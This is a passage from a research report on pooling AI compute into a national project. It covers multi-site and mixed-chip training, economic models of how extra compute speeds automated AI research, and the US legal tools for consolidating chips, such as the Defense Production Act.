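Douillard and colleagues removed that weakness. In their version, a central program updates the shared model with the results of whichever sites have reported, and gives more weight to sites that have processed more data. If one site breaks down or is attacked, the run loses only that site's chips. In a simulation of 1.2 million chips, with the run divided into eight independent groups, the chips spent 88 percent of their time on useful work, compared with 58 percent for the best version of standard training. The method used about a hundredth of the bandwidth.

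The models it produced were about as good as those from the standard method. A 5-billion-parameter model trained with simulated failures averaged 69.8 percent on text tests, against 69.7 percent with the standard method. It scored slightly lower on image tests, 58.6 against 59.4.

In another of their experiments, chips joined a run partway through and left again, as they might in a pooled project if companies lent it their idle chips at night. The run started with four groups of chips and had up to 16 while extra capacity was available. It finished in 62 percent of the time needed without extra chips, almost exactly what perfect use of them would achieve, while standard training took 80 percent. When only one extra group came and went, standard training took 7 percent longer than with no extra chips, because adding the group took time.

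The largest model in these tests had 9 billion parameters, and the experiments used thousands of physical chips, not millions. Douillard and colleagues found that their method compares better with standard training as models grow, which is encouraging. But the largest existing models have hundreds of times as many parameters as the largest one tested.

### Multi-site runs that companies have confirmed

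For years, companies have trained leading models across several buildings or sites. Google used several data centers for Gemini 1 Ultra, according to SemiAnalysis' *Multi-Datacenter Training*, and divided the training of Gemini 2.5 among nearby buildings. OpenAI confirmed that it used more than one cluster for GPT-4.5.

Evidence for longer distances is more limited. Aigazine's *Decentralized AI Training* reports that Nvidia tested training a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centers about 1,000 kilometers apart and achieved over 96 percent of the speed of a single site. Microsoft has linked its Fairwater sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta, which are about 700 miles apart according to GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory*. In Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*, a company manager describes them as a network of sites supporting one training job. Microsoft did not name a model trained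 that way.

China opened a research network in December 2025 that connects data centers in 40 cities with 34,175 miles of fiber. Its operators claim it achieves 98 percent of the efficiency of a single data center, according to Introl, a company that installs data center equipment. That figure is hard to interpret without the size of the model and the number of chips, but the network suggests that a Chinese project would not have to lay all the fiber it needs.

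### Joining chips from different makers

Both national stocks contain chips from several makers, and software is the most immediate obstacle to using them together in one run. Nvidia and AMD each supply a library that moves data between chips, but each works only with that company's chips. General-purpose libraries can connect chips from different makers by copying the data through the servers' main memory, but *HetCCL* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) found that this copying took more than 3.8 times as long as copying data within the chips' own memory. The paper presents a library that sends data directly between chips from different makers.

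A project also needs a working version of its training program for each kind of chip. Anthropic already runs its models on Nvidia, Google and Amazon hardware, so it would have an advantage in using a pooled stock of American chips. Chinese chips are harder to program for. Blablová and Rahman describe the chips' software as buggy, poorly documented and unstable.

Chips also differ in the number formats they support. The H100e totals are based on 8-bit speeds, which can be for integers or floating-point numbers. Training generally needs floating-point numbers, which can represent both very small and very large values, and Huawei's Ascend 910 chips don't support the 8-bit kind. A run that combined them with Nvidia's chips and used one format throughout would need 16-bit numbers, which Nvidia's chips process at half their 8-bit speed. China's H100e total therefore somewhat overstates what its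 chips can do in training.

Chips with less memory hold a smaller part of a model, so engineers who mix chips have to divide the model unevenly and match the work to each chip's speed. Suppose a project combines a million chips with a million others that are half as fast. If every chip gets the same amount of work, the fast ones are idle half the time, and the two million chips do no more than the fast million would alone. If the fast chips get twice as much work as the slow ones, the project's total output is 50% higher.

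Small tests suggest that engineers can avoid most of the speed lost by mixing chips. In *Joint Training on AMD and NVIDIA GPUs*, Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026) reached up to 98 percent of the speed of an all-Nvidia system when training models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Wang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on one Nvidia server and one from another maker, and each step took 7.6 percent longer than on two Nvidia servers.

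Wang and colleagues found that speed rose less than the number of servers. Four mixed servers were 56 percent faster than two Nvidia servers, and eight mixed servers were at most 51 percent faster than four. Four times as many servers therefore gave at most 2.4 times the speed. It is unclear how much of the shortfall came from mixing chips, because they did not test four or eight servers of the same make.

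Douillard and colleagues split their chips into independent groups, each with only one kind of chip, so that different kinds did not need close connections. They trained a 2-billion-parameter model on two generations of Google's TPUs, with the slowest groups at least 18 percent slower than the fastest. When every group had to wait for the others, the chips spent 84 percent of their time on useful work. Without any waiting, the figure rose to 100 percent, but the model was clearly worse. A short wait for late results restored the quality without leaving any chips idle.

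The most practical design for a pooled project is probably to use one kind of chip at each site, with occasional exchanges between sites. But no published test has combined Nvidia, Google, Amazon and Huawei chips in a run of frontier size. *ETH* (2026), a study of mixed training on models with up to 175 billion parameters, combined different Huawei chips in some tests and different Nvidia chips in others, but did not mix the two makes. SpaceX's trouble with mismatched chips at Colossus 1 suggests that mixing chips is harder at full scale than in a laboratory.

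### What a pooled stock could do without new building

The table shows how soon a project could put existing chips to different uses once it had control of them.

| Work | Could existing sites do it? | What could hold it up |
|---|---|---|
| Serving users, synthetic data, rollouts | Yes, on almost any site | A version of the model for each kind of chip |
| Small and medium experiments | Yes, each within one site | Software for each kind of chip |
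| A run that fits on one site | Yes | Moving the current work elsewhere |
| A run across sites with the same chips | Yes, if fast links already exist | New fiber and permits where they don't |
| A run across sites with different chips | Perhaps | No test at frontier scale |
| A run on one campus larger than any today | No | Power, permits and construction |

Final training runs use only a small part of a laboratory's research compute, and most of the rest goes to the kinds of work listed in the first two rows. The physical limits on a single run therefore don't prevent a pooled project from using most of its chips.

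Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that Fairwater Atlanta could complete 23 runs the size of GPT-4's every month, and the site's compute has doubled since then. An American project would need to join sites only for a run too large for Colossus 2, which could handle one about ten times the size of Grok 3's.

A Chinese project would have to join sites much sooner. If it could pool 1.25 million H100e, the estimate above for the end of 2025, and put 30 percent of them into its main run, that run would use 375,000 H100e, or three sites the size of Ulanqab. Ulanqab alone would be large enough in late 2027 if its planned expansion finishes on time. Until then, the project would depend on training across sites, preferably with Huawei chips at all of them. China may already have the experience to run large clusters of domestic chips.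 Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines the delivery company Meituan's claim to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 of them.

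## What extra compute buys a project that automates its research

Even without one giant training run, a pooled project could use most of its chips for research. How much the extra chips would speed up that research depends on whether it is automated. A human staff can use them only to run more experiments, while an automated project can also use them to run more AI researchers.

### Research with a fixed human staff

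Economists often use a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function to describe how two inputs combine. For AI research, the function is

R = [w × E^ρ + (1 − w) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

- R is research output, the amount of research a project does in a given time.
- E is experiment compute, the chips that run trial versions of new ideas.
- L is research labor, the number of researchers adjusted for their skill and speed.
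- w is the weight of experiments relative to labor, between 0 and 1.
- ρ (rho) describes how easily experiments and labor can replace each other. It is at most 1.

When ρ is positive, a project that is short of one input can make up for it with the other, but when ρ is negative, a shortage of either input limits the whole project. When ρ is 0, the formula becomes E^w × L^(1−w).

The function has constant returns to scale, so doubling both inputs doubles the output, and doubling only one raises it by less. Suppose w is 0.5, E and L both start at 1, and a project gets 3.5 times the experiment compute but keeps the same staff. Its output rises to 2.1 times its starting level if ρ is 0.6, 1.9 times if ρ is 0, and 1.6 times if ρ is −1.

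A negative ρ also limits how much research a project can do by adding only compute. The limit is 32 times its original output at a ρ of −0.2, and twice its original output at −1.

### When compute also provides the researchers

The labor of a project staffed by AI depends on its chips:

L = A × K / c

Here K is the compute that runs the AI researchers, c is the compute one of them needed at the start, and A is how much more efficient the software has become since then.

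L could be very large. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates that OpenAI's chips can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day, and that a model uses around 500,000 tokens on a task that takes a human researcher a day. If expert-level AI takes no more compute to run than today's models, that comes to 20 million AI researchers, with a range of 2 million to 200 million.

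Pooling chips lets a project raise E and K together. If both rise x-fold, x factors out of the brackets:

[w × (xE)^ρ + (1 − w) × (xL)^ρ]^(1/ρ) = x × R

A project with 3.5 times the compute therefore does 3.5 times as much research, whatever the value of ρ. Much of the debate over whether compute will hold back automated research is about ρ, which matters more for how far a project can get by improving its software on a fixed number of chips.

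The gain from extra compute is smaller if some research tasks still need people. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) treats research as a large set of tasks, some of which AI can't do, and assumes that progress on one task is a poor substitute for progress on another. Suppose a project's AI researchers supply ten times as much labor as its people, and the project then gets 3.5 times the compute. With the values Tadepalli uses, research output rises 2.1-fold if AI can do 80 percent of the tasks and 3.2-fold if it can do 95 percent. The model leaves out the compute used to run experiments.

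Automation makes extra compute more valuable, but perhaps not hugely so, because laboratories already spend heavily on chips. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, show that if a company divides its research budget efficiently, increasing an input by 1 percent raises output by a percentage equal to that input's share of spending. They cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. If the same split holds for research as a whole, 1 percent more compute raises output by about 0.67 percent when people do the research and by 1 percent when AI does all of it.

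### Losses from working in parallel

Twice as much research doesn't necessarily bring twice as much progress, because two teams may make the same discovery. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) describes two further limits. Some experiments can't start until others have finished, and a million AI researchers are useful only if they can divide up the work and learn from one another's results.

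Economists usually summarize these losses in an exponent, λ (lambda), so that the speed of progress is proportional to R^λ. Combining λ with the effect of compute on research output gives a single exponent, α:

speed of progress ∝ compute^α

α = (percentage rise in research output from 1 percent more compute) × λ

When AI does all the research, the term in brackets is 1 and α equals λ. With a human staff and the two-thirds share above, α is two-thirds of λ. If λ were 0.6, for example, doubling a project's compute would speed up progress by 32 percent with human researchers and by 52 percent with AI researchers.

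The table shows the effect of giving a project 3.5 times the compute. Pooling could plausibly provide that much, since ByteDance's share of Chinese chips implied a roughly threefold gain for a Chinese pool, and Berg and Ho estimated a four- to fivefold gain for an American one.

| α | Speed with 3.5 times the compute | Compute needed to double the speed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.5 times | 10 times |
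| 0.5 | 1.9 times | 4 times |
| 0.8 | 2.7 times | 2.4 times |

The same numbers apply to rival projects. If one project has 3.5 times the compute of another and both are equally good at research, the one with more compute makes progress 1.5 to 2.7 times as fast. The ratio of their research speeds is smaller than the ratio of their compute whenever α is below 1.

Nobody has measured α for a large automated project. Tadepalli's model doesn't allow λ to exceed 1, which would mean that research output grows more than in proportion to parallel work. But Chan and colleagues derive an average λ of 1.40 from historical data on three areas of AI research. This estimate is probably too high to use here. They measure labor by counting authors on published papers, in years when compute was also growing fast, so some of the progress they attribute to researchers may have come from more chips.

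Trammell argues that any fixed exponent overstates the gains from adding researchers at very large scale. No number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, build and test improvements in sequence. A field can use only so many researchers at any given time, and only better tools for dividing and coordinating the work can raise that limit. If 20 million AI researchers are already close to the limit, another 50 million would add little, and a pooled project should use its extra chips for experiments instead.

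AI researchers should be easier to coordinate than people, though. A new copy can start with all the information existing copies have, and copies can share code and experiment records without years of training. That could keep α fairly high even when the number of AI researchers far exceeds the staff of any human laboratory. A range of 0.3 to 0.8 seems reasonable, but it is a guess.

Simple tests could reduce the uncertainty about how much extra compute helps a project that automates its research. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measuring how much they achieve in a fixed time. Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking managers at AI companies how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

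### Can better researchers make up for missing chips?

A project with fewer chips might keep up by using better software to run more AI researchers on the chips it has. That depends on how well their labor can replace experiments, and the main attempt to measure this produced two contradictory results.

Whitfill and Wu (2025) collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for various years between 2014 and 2024 in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* They looked at how each company's mix of compute and staff changed as chips became cheaper relative to wages. They report the elasticity of substitution, σ, which equals 1 / (1 − ρ). Labor can readily replace compute if σ is above 1, but not if it is below 1.

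The baseline estimate of the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers was 2.58. As compute became much cheaper relative to researchers, the companies bought so much more of it that its share of their spending grew, as happens when one input can replace the other.

The alternative estimate, which assumes that researchers need experiments nearly as large as the biggest training runs, was −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that labor can't replace experiments at all. The biggest training runs grew so fast that each such experiment became more expensive relative to wages, even though computing became cheaper. The companies still spent a growing share of their money on experiments, as you would expect if labor couldn't replace them.

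The data are too limited to show which version is right. They include only 27 observations, and Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute. They assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. That assumption fixes the number of near-frontier experiments each company could run, which is one of the inputs the alternative version is supposed to measure. It also conflicts with Josh You's estimate, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, that only about 10 percent of OpenAI's R&D compute went to final training runs that year. The baseline result is fragile too, falling from 2.58 to 0.89 when the price of compute is calculated differently.

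If the alternative version is right, a pooled project can speed up its research only by keeping its main training run smaller than its chips would allow. Suppose it gets 3.5 times the compute and makes its main run 3.5 times larger. Each near-frontier experiment then also needs 3.5 times as much compute, so the project can run no more of them than before. It gets a more capable model from the larger run but doesn't discover new methods any faster.

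Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that small experiments can often replace large ones. Training runs have grown faster than the world's total AI compute, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world can run has fallen over the past decade, but algorithms have kept improving. This is good evidence against the extreme case in which labor can't replace large experiments at all. It is weaker evidence against a milder bottleneck, because labs were doubling or tripling their staff every year, which could have made up for the lost experiments.

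Forethought also points out that more efficient software lets each experiment use less compute, and that the economic studies behind most of the pessimistic estimates examine the effect of adding workers but not of making them smarter. Its best guess for ρ is between −0.2 and 0. At −0.2, unlimited AI labor using the same chips could make progress at most about 30 times faster than today.

That ceiling rises with compute. Ignoring losses from working in parallel, a project with 3.5 times the chips could reach about 110 times today's speed. If compute is a bottleneck, pooling chips becomes more valuable, because a rival with fewer chips can't make up for this with more or better AI researchers. If labor can easily replace experiments, the smaller project has a better chance of catching up through better software, at least until the larger one adopts the same improvements.

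### What tests and laboratories report

Recent models have become good at saving experiment compute. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave eight AI research problems to models and 24 human experts. The model or expert chose the experiments, and a separate coding agent ran them on a single H100, with a limit of 40 hours of chip time. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with compute as the best expert on each problem, with a 95 percent range of 1.15 to 4.37.

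This efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025. At that rate, a project with 3.5 times less compute could make up the difference in five or six months if its rival's models didn't improve, but they would, and both projects may have access to the same models. The test also favors AI, because its problems are small and give quick, clear results. The quality of the models' final answers has improved more slowly, doubling about every 15 months.

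In Jaffe and Sherburn's test, being twice as efficient means reaching the same result in half the time on the same chip. Doubling the number of chips doesn't guarantee that speedup, because it allows more experiments at once but not more rounds of learning from earlier results. Choosing experiments twice as well may therefore be worth more to a project than doubling its chips through pooling.

Models appear weaker at deciding which projects are worth starting. Anthropic tested this by having models choose between proposals for AI safety research in 92 pairs, where experienced researchers had already picked the one they preferred. In August 2026 the best model agreed with them 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing and about 77 percent for other human researchers.

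AI laboratories are already replacing some human labor with compute. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research organization was using 3.1 eight-hour workdays of agent time for every workday of human labor. Until June, agents worked fewer total hours than people. The share of OpenAI's research compute used for coding agents grew 100-fold in six months, according to a company statement that Cunningham and colleagues quote.

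People still do much of the important work. High-level planning was a tiny part of what the agents produced, and people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI is therefore somewhere between the two cases in the formula, and α rises as agents take over more tasks.

OpenAI's researchers ran more experiments per person in August 2026 than at any other time since the company began counting in January 2025. Agents probably helped, but OpenAI's compute also grew a lot over the same period, so the record doesn't show how much each contributed. The company calls compute a "gating factor" that may become more important as other bottlenecks shrink.

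A security restriction in August showed how easily researchers can move compute from one use to another. OpenAI limited where its staff could run its Astra model, and the number of chips used for reinforcement learning on models of that class fell by 59 percent in a week. Researchers moved enough chips to other models to offset about 85 percent of the drop. A project that suddenly received more chips would probably also find uses for them quickly, although each additional experiment may be less useful than the one before.

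### Does a faster project's lead grow?

In the formula, a project with more compute goes through the same stages as a smaller one, but faster. Whether its lead in capability keeps growing depends on whether progress speeds up as the software improves.

The estimates are close to the line between acceleration and slowdown. Tadepalli simulated AI research many times with different plausible values and found that progress accelerated without new chips or people in 49 percent of cases. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates that imply acceleration in all three areas of AI research with data, but the uncertainty range includes a slowdown in two of them. If the central estimates held and nothing else limited progress, it would become ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation.

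Cunningham and colleagues estimate that such acceleration hasn't started yet. They use Epoch AI's index of model capabilities, on which Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7. For the acceleration to start, each extra point would have to make research 15 percent more productive. Since early 2025 the gain per point has been at most about 9 percent, though it seems to be rising.

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* uses simulations in which compute stays constant after AI takes over the research. It concludes that progress averaged over a year would probably be more than three times as fast as before, and could be more than ten times as fast, but not 30 times as fast without a major new approach to AI. A compute advantage would add to that speedup.

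Pooling compute is useful even without this kind of acceleration. If software progress gradually slows, the larger project still reaches each stage sooner, but it would gain a limited head start instead of a widening lead.

### One large project or several

A project that pools the compute of four companies can run an experiment once instead of four times, and it can run tests too large for any one of them. Whether it advances faster depends largely on how much the companies would learn from one another if they stayed separate.

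Suppose a country has four equal projects, each of which would progress at speed 1 on its own. Pooling them gives a project with a speed of 4^α. If they stay separate, each also benefits from some of what the other three discover. Call that useful fraction f, leaving out anything that arrives too late or that the project has already found for itself. Each project then advances at a speed of 1 + 3f, and separate projects do as well as the pooled one when

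f = (4^α − 1) / 3

| α | Speed of the pooled project | Sharing needed for separate projects to match it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.5 | 17% |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 33% |
| 0.8 | 3.0 | 68% |

Separate projects need to share only a few of their discoveries to keep up with a pooled one if researchers get in each other's way badly (low α), but they would have to share most of them if large groups work together well.

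Ideas have spread quickly among AI companies so far, through publications, distillation and staff who change employers. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that openly available models are about four months behind the best closed ones. Automation could slow this spread. As Trammell notes, AIs that do research presumably won't leave to start competitors, and companies can keep their best models in-house. A four-month lag would also matter more if progress were several times faster than today. The case for pooling is therefore probably stronger in a takeoff than now.

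The strongest reason to keep several projects is that they make different mistakes. Copies of one model share its biases, so millions of them may overlook the same idea. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to develop quantum mechanics than an Einstein and a Bohr. A pooled project could run several companies' models, but only if it pooled the models as well as the chips. Developers may also learn to train AI researchers whose ways of thinking vary more than people's do.

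Competition also gives managers a reason to drop failing ideas, and a single project would need to create that incentive another way. It could set up competing teams with their own compute budgets and require them to share results, though its leaders would still decide which teams got more chips.

A country that is behind loses less by pooling its chips in a single project. If China did this while several American laboratories kept publishing and releasing models, the Chinese project could still learn from their independent attempts. If America pooled its chips too, it would lose some of that variety, and China would also lose it if the single American project published nothing.

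## What governments could do to pool compute, and what they have done

If the American government had merged the five largest laboratories at the end of 2025, the combined project would have had about 6.1 million H100e. That is 3.5 times OpenAI's compute and about three times the compute of all the chips inside China. Adding every other running chip that American companies owned would have raised the total to between 5.6 and 7 times OpenAI's compute, but many of those chips were ranking social media posts or serving cloud customers.

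A government can gather chips by paying for them, ordering companies to supply them, helping companies cooperate, buying shares or seizing property. An American president can do most of these to some extent, but would probably need a new law to seize data centers.

### Epoch AI's estimate of a national project

In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission's top recommendation to Congress was a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build artificial general intelligence. Berg and Ho estimated how large such a project could get, assuming that the government starts it, that it pools private companies' chips, and that spending reaches the same share of GDP as the Manhattan Project or the Apollo program did at its peak.

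Spending on the Apollo program peaked at about 0.8 percent of GDP, which would be $244 billion a year today, and spending on the Manhattan Project peaked at about half that. For their first estimate, Berg and Ho assume three years of spending at Apollo's level, with 80 percent going to hardware whose speed per dollar improves by 30 percent a year. That would buy enough chips for a 100-day run of 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

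The second estimate starts from Nvidia's sales. Berg and Ho value the AI hardware already in the United States at $99 billion after depreciation, and they project purchases of about $230 billion a year. The total comes to 27 million H100e, enough for a training run of about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Their headline figure is 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2027, around 500 times Grok 3's training compute and about two years ahead of the trend.

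Berg and Ho estimate that the project would need 7.4 gigawatts of power, more than New York City uses on average. They consider this achievable even at a single location, because companies already planned to install 8.8 gigawatts of gas-fired generation in 2027. But 7.4 gigawatts is only 274 watts per H100e, a third of what Nvidia's GB200 needs. A project using GB200s would need about 22 gigawatts, so the estimate assumes chips that are much more efficient or draw far less than their full power.

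Berg and Ho assume that the project has money and political support, and their study is not a forecast. They warn that a war over Taiwan, one of the more likely reasons to start such a project, could cut off Nvidia's supply of chips. A huge government order would also raise chip prices. A project can't jump straight to a run 500 times larger than the last, because engineers need intermediate runs to find out what breaks.

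Private companies have since overtaken much of this. American companies owned at least 15.6 million H100e at the end of 2025, and if that stock grew as fast as the world's, it passed 27 million around the middle of 2026. OpenAI alone could have about 23 million by the end of 2027 if its growth slows to 3.3-fold a year. The industry's capital spending on AI was approaching $1 trillion in 2026, so Apollo-level spending would now add only about a quarter to that total.

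A government could still consolidate compute. Berg and Ho equate the four- to fivefold gain from consolidation alone to about a year of normal growth. The figures for the end of 2025 support a gain of roughly that size, since it falls between the gains from merging the five laboratories and from pooling every running American chip.

### What public money could rent

A government can rent chips without any special powers. The table shows how many H100e it could rent for a year with different sums, at either the $4.50 an hour that Google agreed to pay SpaceX or the $1.50 an hour implied by OpenAI's 2026 budget.

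| Sum | At $4.50 an hour | At $1.50 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion, set aside in 2025 for defense production | 25,000 | 76,000 |
| $30.4 billion, requested by the Pentagon for defense production in fiscal 2027 | 0.77 million | 2.3 million |
| $244 billion, Apollo's peak share of GDP | 6.2 million | 19 million |

At the higher price, a year of Apollo-level spending would rent about as much compute as the five laboratories used together at the end of 2025. Renting that much at once would push the price up further, and the government would be bidding against the laboratories it wanted to help.

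The first two sums in the table are for the Defense Production Act, the main American law for directing industry toward defense needs, which Congress passed in 1950 at the start of the Korean War. Title III lets the president support companies with loans, loan guarantees, purchases and purchase commitments. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), purchases and similar support worth more than $50 million for one industrial shortfall require an act of Congress. Even at the lower price, $50 million would rent fewer than 4,000 H100e for a year. The president can waive the requirement in a national emergency.

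The Pentagon's request also includes $6.8 billion for critical chemicals, $6.4 billion for strategic materials and $5.6 billion for missiles and munitions.

### Priority orders and allocation

Title I of the Defense Production Act gives the president stronger powers. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) separates them into two kinds. The first is the priority order, which moves the government to the front of the queue for something a company already sells. The government uses this power regularly, including for software. The second kind lets the president make a company accept a contract and "allocate materials, services, and facilities" as the national defense requires.

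A government could build a large project quickly by placing priority orders for new chips. The world's AI compute grows about 3.3-fold a year, so about 70 percent of the compute that exists at the end of a year arrived during that year. A government that claimed a large part of Nvidia's deliveries for twelve months could assemble the country's largest project without taking any chips already in use. It would still have to pay for the chips and find buildings with enough power.

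Priority orders could also cover chips that are already running and available for rent. Under the Act's regulations, a company can normally reject an order for a service it doesn't perform. Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle would have difficulty using that defense because they rent out AI chips. Meta had no cloud business in 2025, so it could have argued that it didn't provide the service. Google could make the same argument about the chips that run its search engine.

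The president would need the allocation power to take those chips. The government used it during the Korean War to divide aluminum and copper between military and civilian production. Two administrations used it during the coronavirus pandemic to redirect medical supplies. Rozenshtein cites the former military judge James Baker, who found that presidents have hardly used it otherwise since the 1950s. The word "facilities" might cover a data center, but no court has settled whether the president could assign one company's data centers to another company's research.

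Title I of the Defense Production Act also requires the president to find first that the material is scarce and essential to national defense, and that the government can't otherwise get it without seriously disrupting the civilian market. AI chips would probably meet that test in 2026. The harder obstacle is the major questions doctrine, under which courts doubt that a vague law gives the executive branch vast economic power. The Supreme Court used it to strike down the core of President Trump's emergency tariffs. The act is a better basis for compulsion than the law behind the tariffs, because Congress clearly meant it to let presidents direct industry. But an order to merge the work of five companies would go much further than an order for the next shipment of chips.

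If the president issued an order, most companies would probably comply at first, because refusing is a crime. They could ask a court to suspend the order, which courts sometimes do within days. The Act also protects a company from damages when obeying an order forces it to break another contract. If Google had promised chips to Anthropic, for example, it could give them to the government instead without owing Anthropic damages.

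An allocation order could move chips to a national project, but not the people who know how to use them. Researchers can resign, and if many did, OpenAI or Anthropic might be of little use to the project.

### How long the Act remains in force

Most of the Defense Production Act is temporary, and Congress has extended it more than 50 times. The temporary parts lapsed in October and November 2025, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, and Congress then extended them twice, first to January 2026 and then to September. A spending law that the president signed on September 2 extended them again, to December 11, 2026 (Congressional Record, 2026). The law passed 90 to 6 in the Senate and 370 to 48 in the House, according to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*, but it also kept most of the government funded, so the votes don't measure support for the Act alone.

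A lapse in the Defense Production Act might be temporary. One began in October 1990 and lasted ten months, through the whole Gulf War, before Congress renewed the Act and backdated the renewal to the day it had expired (Neenan and Nicastro 2023, *The Defense Production Act of 1950*). But a company facing an order during such a gap would have a good reason to delay, since it couldn't know whether Congress would renew the Act retroactively again.

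The next long extension of the Act may come with tighter limits. A bill to extend it to 2031 passed the House Committee on Financial Services by 41 votes to 0 in April 2026. The bill would allow priority orders only after the government declares a national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. As of mid-August, it had no Senate counterpart. A proposed amendment published by the House Rules Committee (2026) would also stop the president from controlling the civilian distribution of any material for more than a year, or about a year and a half with an extension.

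Neither limit would prevent a determined president from pooling chips. Presidents often declare national emergencies, and a year and a half is a long time when compute more than triples every year. The time limit would matter more for a project meant to last longer.

### Cooperation with antitrust protection

Competing laboratories that agreed to combine their research could face an antitrust suit. Title VII of the Act could protect them through a voluntary agreement, in which the government brings companies together to plan for a defense need and participants gain a legal defense against antitrust claims over their actions under the agreement. The attorney general first has to find that no less anticompetitive arrangement would work. Neenan and Nicastro note that Congress has made the antitrust protection permanent, so it would survive a lapse of the rest of the Act.

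The government has used such agreements to secure shipping for the military and, in 2020, to coordinate the supply of medical equipment. An agreement among AI laboratories could let them lend each other chips, run joint experiments, or keep their chips and share only results. In the calculation above with α at 0.5, four equal laboratories progress as fast as a single pooled project once each benefits from a third of the others' discoveries. A voluntary agreement to share only results might therefore provide much of the benefit of pooling compute.

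The weakness is that companies can refuse to join. The leading laboratory has the most to lose from sharing and would probably want something in return, such as public money or first use of the results. Laboratories that joined might also hold back their best ideas, and the government would have trouble noticing.

### Buying shares

The American government now buys shares in companies it considers strategic. In August 2025 it took about 10 percent of the chipmaker Intel in exchange for grants it had already promised. It also received a "golden share" in U.S. Steel that lets the president veto certain decisions, such as moving the headquarters abroad. The House bill would set conditions on using the Defense Production Act for such investments.

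A small stake does not give the government control of a laboratory's chips. Google and Amazon both own shares in Anthropic, which still competes with both. To decide what a laboratory did with its compute, the government would need a majority of the votes or special rights like those it has at U.S. Steel. If it controlled two laboratories, it could push them to merge, but other shareholders could sue if the terms were bad for them.

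Owning shares in a laboratory could make other steps easier for a government. A laboratory that is short of cash might accept public investment, and the government could ask for priority access to its compute as a condition. Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on chips, so a fall in revenue could leave either short of cash.

### Seizure

Berg and Ho suggest that the government could requisition electricity from nearby power plants under the Defense Production Act. The original Act included a power to requisition property, but Neenan and Nicastro report that Congress let it lapse on June 30, 1953. The Act's allocation power might still let the president direct electricity to a data center, but the plant would remain its owner's property.

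A president can't easily seize data centers without authorization from Congress. In April 1952, President Truman ordered the seizure of most American steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 against the seizure in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* because Congress had not authorized it. The requisition power was still in force then, but the government had considered its procedures too slow. A president who seized data centers now would have an even weaker case, because Congress has since deliberately let that power expire.

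One surviving law, the Military Selective Service Act, comes close to letting the government requisition compute. The act, better known as the basis for the draft, lets the president take over a plant whose owner refuses to fill certain defense orders. It covers articles and materials for the armed forces, so it would apply more clearly to a chip factory than to a cloud company. Congress could also pass a new requisition law, and might do so quickly in a war or a severe AI crisis.

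Even a lawful seizure would be expensive. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay just compensation for property it takes, which usually means market value. Epoch AI's cost figures for a hypothetical 10-gigawatt training run imply a price of about $26,000 per H100e, including the data centers. At that price, the chips and buildings used by the four laboratories other than OpenAI at the end of 2025 would cost about $115 billion. Older chips would be worth less, but the owners would also claim for lost business. In *Kimball Laundry Co. v. United States* (1949), the Army had taken over a laundry for several years, and the Supreme Court held that the owner was entitled to compensation for the loss of its customer routes. Google could make a similar but far larger claim for the loss of its advertising customers.

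Laboratories that rent their chips, as OpenAI and Anthropic do, might get no compensation if the government requisitioned those chips. In 1918 the US government requisitioned a steel company's entire output for the year, so the company could not fulfill its contract with one customer. The Supreme Court denied that customer compensation in *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923) because the government had taken the steel, not the contract. A court might treat the lease of a whole data center differently, since a lease is itself property.

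### What the American government has done

The clearest threat to use the Defense Production Act against an AI laboratory concerned how the military could use its models, not pooling chips. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed that all the Pentagon's AI contracts should allow "any lawful use". Anthropic's contract banned the use of its Claude models for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Bloomberg Law's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026) reports that at a meeting on February 24, officials told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to accept the Pentagon's terms by that Friday. If he didn't, they said, the government might invoke the Act or declare Anthropic a risk to the military's supply chain.

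Rozenshtein considers two orders the Pentagon might have issued. The first would have required Anthropic to supply the same model without the contractual limits. The government could argue that this was an existing product on new terms, and Anthropic could reply that it had never sold Claude that way. The second would have forced Anthropic to retrain Claude without its built-in restrictions. That looks much more like demanding a new product, and would also raise the question of whether training a model is protected speech.

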